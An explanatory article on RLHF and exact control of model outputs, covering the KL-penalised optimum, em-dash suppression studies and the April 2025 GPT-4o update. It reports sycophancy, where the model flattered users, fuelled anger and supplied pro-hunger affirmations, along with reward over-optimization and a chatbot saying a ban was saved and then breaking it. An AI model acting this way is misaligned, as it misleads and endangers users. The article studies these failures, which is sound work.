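# Fine-grained control of generative model outputs and the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback

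## How human feedback trains a model, and what exact control would require

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other material on request. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the most familiar. Many different answers would satisfy most requests, such as a question about better sleep, but some requests allow almost no variation. A publisher may want a certain character never to appear. A programmer may need output in a data format that other software can read, and a company may want a joking tone in one product and nowhere else. Fine-grained control means making a model's output meet exact specifications like these, which is a stricter demand than general quality.

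Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned language models into usable assistants, relies on people comparing whole answers and picking the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those they picked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that its author still updates, traces the method from a 2017 experiment with Atari games, through work on summarising text, to OpenAI's InstructGPT models of 2022 and to ChatGPT. Developers adopted it for goals that nobody could write down as a rule, such as a helpful manner or a tactful tone. Exact goals, such as "no semicolons", are mostly easy to state but hard to train this way, because the training relies on overall impressions of an answer.

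Developers want finer control partly to make models more reliable and partly to limit misuse. A program that reads a model's output breaks if one bracket is missing, and a user who asked for 200 words notices if they get 260. As for misuse, pre-release versions of GPT-4 would give advice on buying unlicensed guns, laundering money and synthesising dangerous chemicals, according to an explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The two motives can conflict. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) faced this conflict when users asked for something harmful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, they put helpfulness first during training, then told their raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

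### The pipeline

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens drawn gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to each prompt, called the policy in reinforcement learning. Exact control of a model means exact control of this distribution, including the probabilities of unlikely answers.

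Pretraining produces the first version of the model's output distribution by training the model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. CSET gives the example of pretrained GPT-3, which may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the question were on an exam.

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into an assistant in stages, and theirs is still the pipeline people usually explain because they published the details. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote answers, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, SFT raises the probability of the token that the human writer used.

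Comparisons came next. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the method yields a lot of comparisons for the effort. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual way of connecting scores to choices, the Bradley-Terry formula:

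P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and the prediction depends only on the gap between them. With a gap of 0, the formula predicts an even split among raters. With a gap of 1, it predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

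The last stage is reinforcement learning proper. The model answers fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this process would wander into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The full objective, for a prompt x and an answer y, is

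maximise: average of r(x, y) − beta × KL(policy, reference)

The KL term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)). An answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference model did adds beta × log 10 to the penalty each time it appears. Lowering beta lets training move the policy further from the reference model to increase reward.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT also obeyed explicit limits such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" more often than GPT-3 did. It still sometimes broke them, and the mathematics of the training objective helps to explain why.

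### What the objective asks for

The objective has an exact solution. As Rafailov and colleagues show, building on earlier work, the best possible policy is

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. They also point out what happens without the penalty: the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and it does so even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

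Suppose that 90% of the reference model's answers to some prompt open with an unwanted stock phrase. The reward model scores every answer without the phrase 0.5 higher than every answer with it, and beta is 0.1. The formula multiplies the weight of the answers with the phrase by exp(−0.5 / 0.1), about 0.0067, relative to the rest. Their weight drops from 0.9 to 0.0061, while the weight of the other answers stays at 0.1. The phrase now opens 0.0061 / 0.1061 of the answers, or 5.7%.

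That is a large improvement on 90%. A wider gap of about 0.91 reduces the share to 0.1%, and a gap of about 1.6 reduces it to one in a million. At this beta, each further tenfold cut requires widening the gap by another 0.23. No finite gap reduces the share to zero if the reference model gives the answer a probability above zero, because that probability is multiplied by the exponential of a finite number, which is always positive. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes this condition in its problem statement, for every answer.

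The result depends heavily on beta. With the same gap of 0.5, the phrase remains in 77% of answers when beta is 0.5 and in 0.04% when beta is 0.05. But beta applies to every feature the reward model scores, so lowering it to remove one phrase also weakens the constraint on all the others, including those scored wrongly. This risks reward over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

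The 5.7% policy, which uses the phrase in about one answer in seventeen, scores very slightly higher on the objective than a policy that never uses it. If a clean answer has a reward of 0 and an offending one a reward of −0.5, the reference model scores −0.45 and the optimum, the 5.7% policy, scores −0.224. A policy that dropped the phrase altogether and kept the remaining answers in their old proportions would score −0.230, because removing the last lapses would raise the average reward by 0.029 but add 0.034 to the penalty.

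Prohibiting an output entirely requires a different target distribution. For a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word, Korbak and colleagues multiply the reference probability of each answer y by b(y), which is 0 if the answer contains a curse and 1 otherwise, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. (The printed definition mistakenly swaps the two values.) Answers with curses get a probability of zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. No finite reward reproduces this target, but a filter that discards answers with curses and samples again comes close without any training.

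Real training runs do not reach the optimum, so these percentages describe an ideal case. The penalty may also matter less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty did little more than stopping early would have. At the same distance from the reference model, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward.

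The ideal case still applies beyond the classic pipeline. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = beta × log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + beta × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. The resulting loss lets developers train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. This method, called direct preference optimization (DPO), is simpler to run and aims at the same optimum.

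Faults are harder to prevent in longer answers, because a model generates one token at a time while a prohibition applies to the whole answer. If each token independently has a 0.001 probability of producing a fault, a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, of containing none, so about 63% of such answers contain at least one. Reducing that share to 1% would require a rate of about one fault per 100,000 tokens. Real faults tend to cluster, so some answers contain several and others none, but a limit on faults in long answers still requires a much stricter limit per token.

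### One verdict on a whole answer

The worked example assumed that the reward model scores answers containing the stock phrase lower than clean ones. Without that gap, the phrase would still appear in 90% of answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that raters favour the clean answer 62% of the time, and a gap of 0.91 means 71%. Mild preferences would therefore be enough if the reward model learned them accurately.

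Suppose a rater compares two 600-word answers about a tenant's rights. One is more accurate and better organised, but ends with an offer of further help that the rater finds faintly irritating. The rater sensibly picks it anyway. The dataset records only that this answer beat the other, which is at most one bit of information. Fitting the reward model raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and any feature that distinguishes the two could be rewarded, including the irritating offer.

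Separating the offer's effect from that of accuracy requires other comparisons, in which accurate answers lack the offer and inaccurate ones have it. Distinguishing a weak preference, such as 52%, from a coin toss at the usual 95% confidence takes about 2,400 comparisons in which nothing else differs systematically. If the offer tends to appear in the better answers, even a huge dataset can leave it with a positive score. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group about 70% of the time. Those figures cover all kinds of answers, so they don't measure how consistently raters would object to one particular phrase. In the formula, perfectly consistent objections would require an infinite gap in scores.

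Reinforcement learning then works from the same coarse signal. Lambert contrasts the per-token updates of SFT with RLHF, which tunes an answer as a whole. For InstructGPT, the reward model gave one score per answer, and only the KL penalty applied at each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore involves 1,000 choices but receives only one score for quality. Averaging over many answers recovers some of the detail, because a habit that regularly appears in high-scoring answers becomes more likely. But when a rare mistake appears in an otherwise excellent answer, training reinforces it as much as the rest of the answer.

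During evaluation, the raters in that project also recorded finer judgments, marking separately whether an output satisfied a constraint in the instruction, whether it made things up, and whether it gave harmful advice, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings.

### The 2023 survey, and post-training since

By 2023, RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Its weaknesses were common knowledge inside the companies but not well documented outside them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) collects these problems and sorts them by stage (the human feedback, the reward model, the policy), adding two that come from training the reward model and the policy together. It classes 13 of the 23 problems as tractable, meaning that better RLHF could reasonably address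 them, and 10 as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF.

The survey gives four of the ten problems with feedback its harsher label. People cannot judge difficult work well. In one experiment that the survey cites, raters with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. People can also be misled, good data costs money, and richer feedback takes more effort to give. The survey illustrates the limits of simple comparisons with two types of action. Type A is always worth 1 to the rater. Type B is worth 10, but raters recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise put it at 0. Raters value B at 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so training can penalise a serious fault very little if raters seldom notice it.

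Four of the five problems with the reward model are also fundamental. One is that a single score cannot represent people who disagree, so the majority's preferences prevail. The problems with the policy are more mixed. Loss of variety, biases inherited from pretraining, and weakness against hostile users count as tractable, while a policy that goes wrong in situations unlike its training counts as fundamental. Casper and colleagues call the boundary between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and they judged tractability by where a remedy might come from, not by how soon. They were also careful not to blame RLHF for every problem. For example, pretrained models already flatter users, and RLHF amplified this in some cases, but they left open how much of the flattery RLHF causes.

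The survey is now best read as history, because developers have done roughly what its definition of "fundamental" implied and added methods other than RLHF. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", which is everything that follows large-scale pretraining. He divides post-training into SFT, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's outputs in place of a learned reward model. The preferences need not all come from humans either. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model does part of the comparing according to written instructions.

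Two published recipes combine these methods. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert helped to write, used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied much more on RLVR for its reasoning model R1. It started with more than 100,000 worked reasoning samples, ran RLVR until the gains levelled off, fine-tuned on about 800,000 filtered answers, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that combined program checks with preference rewards. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run many rounds and do not publish the full details, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether RLHF caused a fault in one of their current models. The cause may equally be the example answers, an automatic check, or pretraining.

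A more exact reward removes some of the confusion in human comparisons, but it does not change the form of the optimal policy. If training keeps a KL penalty and a finite reward, the policy still gives some probability to answers that break the rule.

### Kinds of exact goal

How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the model. The simplest case is a feature, such as a character or a phrase, that must never appear. Every answer containing that feature must have zero probability, and the worked example shows how training on finite rewards brings the probability close to zero but never exactly to it.

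A verifiable constraint is a requirement that a short program can check, such as a word count or a valid data format. A ban on a character is also verifiable, so the categories overlap. But most verifiable constraints come with the request and change from one request to the next, so the model has to learn to obey limits in general, including combinations that never came up in training. The checking program is perfectly accurate, however, and the developer can use it to give rewards, reject bad outputs, or block wrong tokens as the model writes.

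For some goals, a trait is right in one setting and wrong in all others. The reward model scores the answer together with the prompt, so it can in principle give the same joke a high score in one setting and a low score in another. It will do so only if its training comparisons cover both settings. The policy uses the same parameters in every setting, so rewarding a habit in one setting may make it more likely in the others.

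A goal about a distribution is odder because no single output can meet or violate it. For example, a model asked to toss a coin should answer "heads" half the time. A rater comparing "heads" with "tails" has no reason to prefer either, and equal rewards leave their proportions the same as in the reference model. Casper and colleagues mention gender balance as a preference of this type. It can be judged only across many outputs, but the standard pipeline scores each output separately.

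Limits on harmful content are the hardest to state. The same explanation of how a pathogen spreads can help a nursing student or a poisoner, and no short program can distinguish the two. Developers can train a model to refuse, or to give "safe completions", which are answers as helpful as safety limits allow. Either way, some people will deliberately search for failures. Casper and colleagues thought RLHF seemed to improve average behaviour, but found its effect on the worst case unclear. CSET adds that fine-tuning does not remove a harmful capability and only keeps the model from showing it in most circumstances. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

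## The em dash: forbidding a single character

The em dash is the long horizontal stroke that sets off a phrase or breaks a sentence in two. Most keyboards have no key for it, so a person needs a shortcut or a menu, while a language model produces it as easily as a comma. By 2025 many readers took it as a sign of machine writing. In *The Em Dash*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, a man who writes a newsletter on grocery deals describes how a stranger on Reddit accused him of using ChatGPT because of his dashes. People who did use ChatGPT therefore had a reason to want it to stop using em dashes, and that instruction is easy to state and to check.

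Asking ChatGPT to avoid em dashes did not reliably work. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, one user describes banning the character, being told repeatedly that ChatGPT had saved the preference, and then finding more em dashes in the same conversation. Another user selected a sentence containing an em dash and asked ChatGPT to remove it, but the revision also contained one. In a second thread, *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, a user complains that the dashes return two drafts after each reminder. Users shared elaborate prompts, including one that casts the model as a student whose professor gives a zero for a single em dash. These complaints don't show how common the failure was.

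On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would now obey users who banned em dashes in their custom instructions, a settings field that applies across conversations. He called this a "small-but-happy win". The company had released GPT-5.1 two days earlier, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the most-used version as better at following instructions.

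The fix was partial. According to heise's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI claimed only that ChatGPT had become better at avoiding the dash when custom instructions forbid it, and did not change the default behavior. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em-dash habit, because punctuation matters* warned that a request in an ordinary prompt might still fail. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reported that some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT still using the dash after being told not to. OpenAI had also made ChatGPT write an apology for "ruining the em dash" that contained an em dash.

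### Freeburg's counts

None of those reports gives a failure rate. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, a preprint by an independent researcher, measured how often models use the character and how far instructions reduce it. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepSeek wrote 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. They wrote one set with no further instruction and another with a request for flowing prose without markdown, the plain-text code in which a # makes a heading and a hyphen makes a list item. The essays came to about 240,000 words. (Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only three topics per condition, because of rate limits.)

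The request removed nearly all the markdown from every model's essays, but its effect on em dashes varied widely. GPT-4.1 went from 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words to 9.10, Claude Opus 4.6 from 9.09 to 0.19, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.53 to zero. Meta's two Llama models used none in either condition, across about 40,000 words.

Freeburg then ran a separate test on four models, adding a condition that banned em dashes by name. The results, in em dashes per 1,000 words, were:

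| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The combined ban cut GPT-4.1's rate by two thirds, to 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words, which is little use to someone who wants none. If the dashes fell at random, about 2% of its 1,000-word essays would have none, compared with about 21% for DeepSeek V3, which averaged 1.57. Dashes probably cluster, so the true shares may be higher, but Freeburg reports only rates. GPT-4.1 did worse in longer pieces. When the prompt asked for 5,000 words, it used 6.97 em dashes per 1,000 words despite the explicit ban, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 12.91 to zero.

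The zeros in the table are also imprecise. A model that produces no em dashes in 10,000 words, the usual sample per condition in the main study, could still have a true rate of up to 0.3 per 1,000 words at 95% confidence. At that rate, about one 1,000-word essay in four would contain an em dash. The measured rates are noisy too. With no restriction, GPT-5.4's rate was 1.43 in the main study and 0.75 in the later test.

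For comparison, Freeburg counted em dashes in eight published essays by human writers, totaling 57,232 words. The essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words, with a range of 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 exceeded that average even when explicitly told not to use em dashes, but its unrestricted rate was well within the essays' range. By 99% Invisible's count, *Jane Eyre* has a dash every ninety words, or about 11 per 1,000. Part of what readers call overuse is office email using dashes at the rate of a nineteenth-century novel.

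### Where the habit comes from

Freeburg attributes the em dash habit to both pretraining and human feedback. Much of the well-organised text on the web, such as software documentation, is written in markdown, which separates parts with hyphens and rows of hyphens. Freeburg argues that models trained on this text learn to mark boundaries with dashes in general. The em dash is the one dash that is also ordinary punctuation in prose, so models keep using it when told to drop markdown. Human raters, many of them used to technical writing, then prefer answers that look organised and articulate, and training on their preferences strengthens the habit.

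The em dash is not part of markdown, as Freeburg acknowledges, so the theory depends on models generalising from one kind of dash to another. Freeburg's figures for unrestricted essays provide some support for this link, since models that used more markdown tended to use more em dashes, with a correlation of about 0.6. But the twelve models came from five companies, so they are not independent data points, and Claude Opus 4.6 used little markdown but many em dashes.

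The suppression tests are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that drops its headings but keeps its dashes may just be following a prompt that mentions headings and not dashes. Instruction-following would explain equally well why dash use falls further once the prompt names the dash. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to falsify, because it explains high rates by tuning that amplified the tendency and low rates by tuning that suppressed it.

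Showing that preference training amplifies the habit would require comparing a model before and after that training. In Freeburg's one such comparison, em dashes became less frequent, falling from 0.49 per 1,000 words in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.00 in the tuned version. The zero is credible because the tuned model also produced none in the main study. The base model's rate, however, is based on four dashes in 8,186 words, which could all have come from one essay. It is also far below the human mean, so it is weak evidence that pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use dashes.

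A comparison between the base and tuned versions of a model family that uses many dashes is still missing. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base versions of their models. Freeburg lists DeepSeek's as unavailable too, but DeepSeek published a base version of V3, so someone with enough hardware could run the test. Even a clear result would not show how much RLHF itself contributes to the dashes, because Freeburg uses "RLHF" for all tuning after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning.

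In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke attributes the habit to old books. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in late 2022, barely used the character, he writes, while GPT-4o used it about ten times as often and GPT-4.1 used it even more. In the same period, AI companies sought more high-quality text, and court filings show that Anthropic began scanning printed books in February 2024. Goedecke suspects that OpenAI did something similar and that many of the books were old. Dash use in English peaked around 1860 at about 0.35% of the word count, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades.

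The timing is suggestive, but the 1860 peak is too low to explain GPT-4.1's usage. The peak works out at 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, and GPT-4.1 used three times that in Freeburg's essays. Goedecke calls his theory largely speculative and wonders why models would reproduce Melville's punctuation without the rest of his style.

Other writers attribute the habit to the way language models work. According to Lamba, in *The Optionality Trap*, Maria Sukhareva argued that a dash is often a shorter way to join clauses than the words that would replace it. That advantage should apply to every language model, so the absence of em dashes in Llama's output counts heavily against it as a full explanation. Chambers, in *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, found the same pattern in a quick test of 27 models. Eight Llama models used no em dashes. Palmyra X4, from the company Writer, also used none,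 but its successor, X5, used 2.17 per 100 words. Each model wrote only five short paragraphs, but a jump that large is unlikely to be chance.

Raters' taste remains the most plausible reason for the high rates of em dashes. Goedecke tested one version of this idea, that the dash came from the English used by raters in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria. He accepts that their English is the source of GPT-4o's frequent use of "delve". But in a collection of Nigerian English, em dashes made up only 0.022% of words, less than a tenth of the general rate. That counts against the dialect theory, though raters can reward a style they don't use themselves.

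They may find the dash educated or literary. Freeburg objects that semicolons have similar prestige but don't resist suppression in the same way, though the study reports no counts of semicolons. Altman's account supports the taste explanation. In an interview with the podcaster Theo Von, which 99% Invisible plays, he says that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes". This is first-hand evidence that OpenAI raised the rate on purpose, presumably after pretraining. He does not say whether it used ratings, example answers or some other means, and no one has traced the dash to a particular reward, whereas the goblin habit discussed later was traced to one.

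Chambers points out that raters judge one answer at a time, and an em dash is good punctuation in a single answer. The overuse shows only across many answers, so raters could keep rewarding the dash without approving of how often the model uses it.

### Getting to zero

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both produced no em dashes in Freeburg's test when told not to use them. GPT-5.4 used few even without a ban, which suggests that OpenAI lowered the default. Altman had told Von that the dashes annoyed him and that "we should fix that", though OpenAI has not explained what it changed. Claude Opus 4.6 used many by default but stopped on request, which looks more like a general improvement in following instructions. In both cases, training removed a fault that had seemed stubborn in GPT-4.1. To train for this, a developer can write prompts that ban a character, count it in the answers with a short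 program, and penalise every occurrence. Raters comparing whole answers seldom provide such a clear signal. A finite penalty still leaves a small probability of failure, for the reasons given in the previous section, but that probability can be low enough to satisfy most users.

Some models still use dashes often by default. Keleher, in *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from*, counted dashes in short posts by 17 models, using five prompts he chose because they invite dashes. Dashes made up 0.182% of the characters from GPT-4.1, 0.123% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.071% from GPT-5.5. At roughly six characters per word, that is about 11, 7 and 4 dashes per 1,000 words. He didn't tell the models to avoid dashes, so the counts don't measure how well they would follow such an instruction.

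In his results, Llama 4 Maverick used no em dashes but 13 en dashes, which are slightly shorter, with a space on each side. A program that looks only for em dashes would pass an answer that replaced them with en dashes, but the user would probably be no happier.

A stricter method blocks the character while the model writes. Some programming interfaces let developers add a number to the model's raw score for a chosen token before the software converts scores into probabilities. Adding −100 multiplies the token's odds by about 4 × 10^−44, which is effectively zero. But one character can appear in many tokens, and the model could still write it using any token left unblocked. The programmer sam-paech's *squash the em-dash* lists 54 entries to block for GPT-4o, including single tokens that join a dash to a word such as "and" or "the", and several look-alike dashes.

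Newer OpenAI models do not appear to offer this option. The software developer Schmalbach tried it on nine of them, from GPT-5.2 Chat to the GPT-5.6 series, and every one returned an error. When he instead put a list of banned expressions in the prompt, two of five articles lost or changed information, while all five written without the list kept their meaning. Find-and-replace on the finished text still removes every em dash, but someone then has to repair the sentences.

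## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version praised and agreed with users so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. A short program cannot count instances of flattery the way it can count em dashes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for them.

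### The update and its reversal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the whole update, including any improvements.

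The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape the final model. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs data is a likely but unproven cause.

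OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and attributed the flattery to too much focus on "short-term feedback". It mentioned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of training, while the company's longer post of 2 May described an additional reward based on them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood this to be the first such reward and thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

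OpenAI tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares results from a small share of users given the new version with results from the rest, and people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

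The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly to get thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether it gets them by being right or by being agreeable.

### How pleasing can replace being right

A reward that combines several qualities rises when any one of them rises. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a flawed business plan and gets one of two answers, which we'll give invented scores. One points out the flaw and scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for pleasantness. The other praises the plan and scores 0.4 for accuracy and 0.9 for pleasantness. If accuracy makes up 70% of the reward and pleasantness the rest, the critical answer wins by 0.69 to 0.55. If accuracy makes up only half, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.55. The order flips when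 accuracy's share falls below about 58%.

If the reference model flatters in 20% of its answers and beta is 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy implies that training on the first reward cuts that share to 6%, while training on the second raises it to 40%. A developer could cause a change of this size without intending to reward flattery, by adding a new signal that dilutes the old one. OpenAI's description of the April update fits this pattern, although the company did not disclose how it weighted the signals.

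### A score that rises while quality falls

Even with well-chosen weights, a learned reward contains errors that training can exploit, a problem called reward over-optimization. Later work still builds on the standard demonstration of it, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more preference judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them, and then optimized language models against the proxies while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

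The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed too, reached a peak and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, these formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and larger reward models showed less of the effect. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. In the second, the gain returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

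Random error alone would not produce the fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, picking high-scoring answers partly means picking lucky ones. The true score then rises more slowly than the proxy, half as fast if the true score and the noise have equal variance, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that something else must cause the fall, or that the noise has a different form.

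One possibility is that a bad answer starts out rare and becomes common under strong optimization. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The model produces the first two 49% of the time each, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. It produces the third only 2% of the time, with an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious component in the reward gives this output the highest score. Average acceptability starts at 0.74. Across the model's ordinary outputs, the reward and true acceptability are positively correlated, so gentle optimization raises the average, and a developer who checked the reward model on those outputs would find little wrong with it. Strong optimization concentrates on the third output and lowers the average towards 0.4.

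*Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly finds that, for larger sets of answers, over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring ones. A proxy reward that ranks the best 10% correctly can misrank the rest and still come close to the best achievable win rate at a moderate KL divergence. When a user has a false belief, the top-scoring answers may include both good corrections and polished agreement, and the reward model's ability to distinguish the two matters most among these answers.

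More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the earlier set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit set by the data by only about 40%. The measured peaks followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy model. The preferences were again simulated, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

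Human data shows a related effect. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one reward model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first stopped carrying over to the second. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO degrades similarly at high KL divergence, even though it has no separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less. Reward models that reason before they score do better than simpler ones on validation tests, but that advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

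Lambert calls over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. That seems right as a warning, but too strong as a prediction that true quality will rise and then fall in every run. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is harmless because it still ranks them correctly. Depending on where the errors lie, true quality can also improve throughout, decline at once, or decline and then recover. OpenAI published no training scores for the April update, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4o's quality peaked and then fell during training or its reward was badly weighted from the start.

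### Whether raters reward agreement

Either explanation requires feedback that sometimes favours agreement. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found early evidence of this in human preference data. After they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, raters were still more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. The 2023 survey of RLHF's problems noted that pretrained models flatter users too, so the open question was how much preference training adds.

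Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answer it for the idealised optimum. Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the user, and let m1 and m0 be the averages of exp(r / beta) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. Then

change in the share that agree = p × (1 − p) × (m1 − m0) / Z

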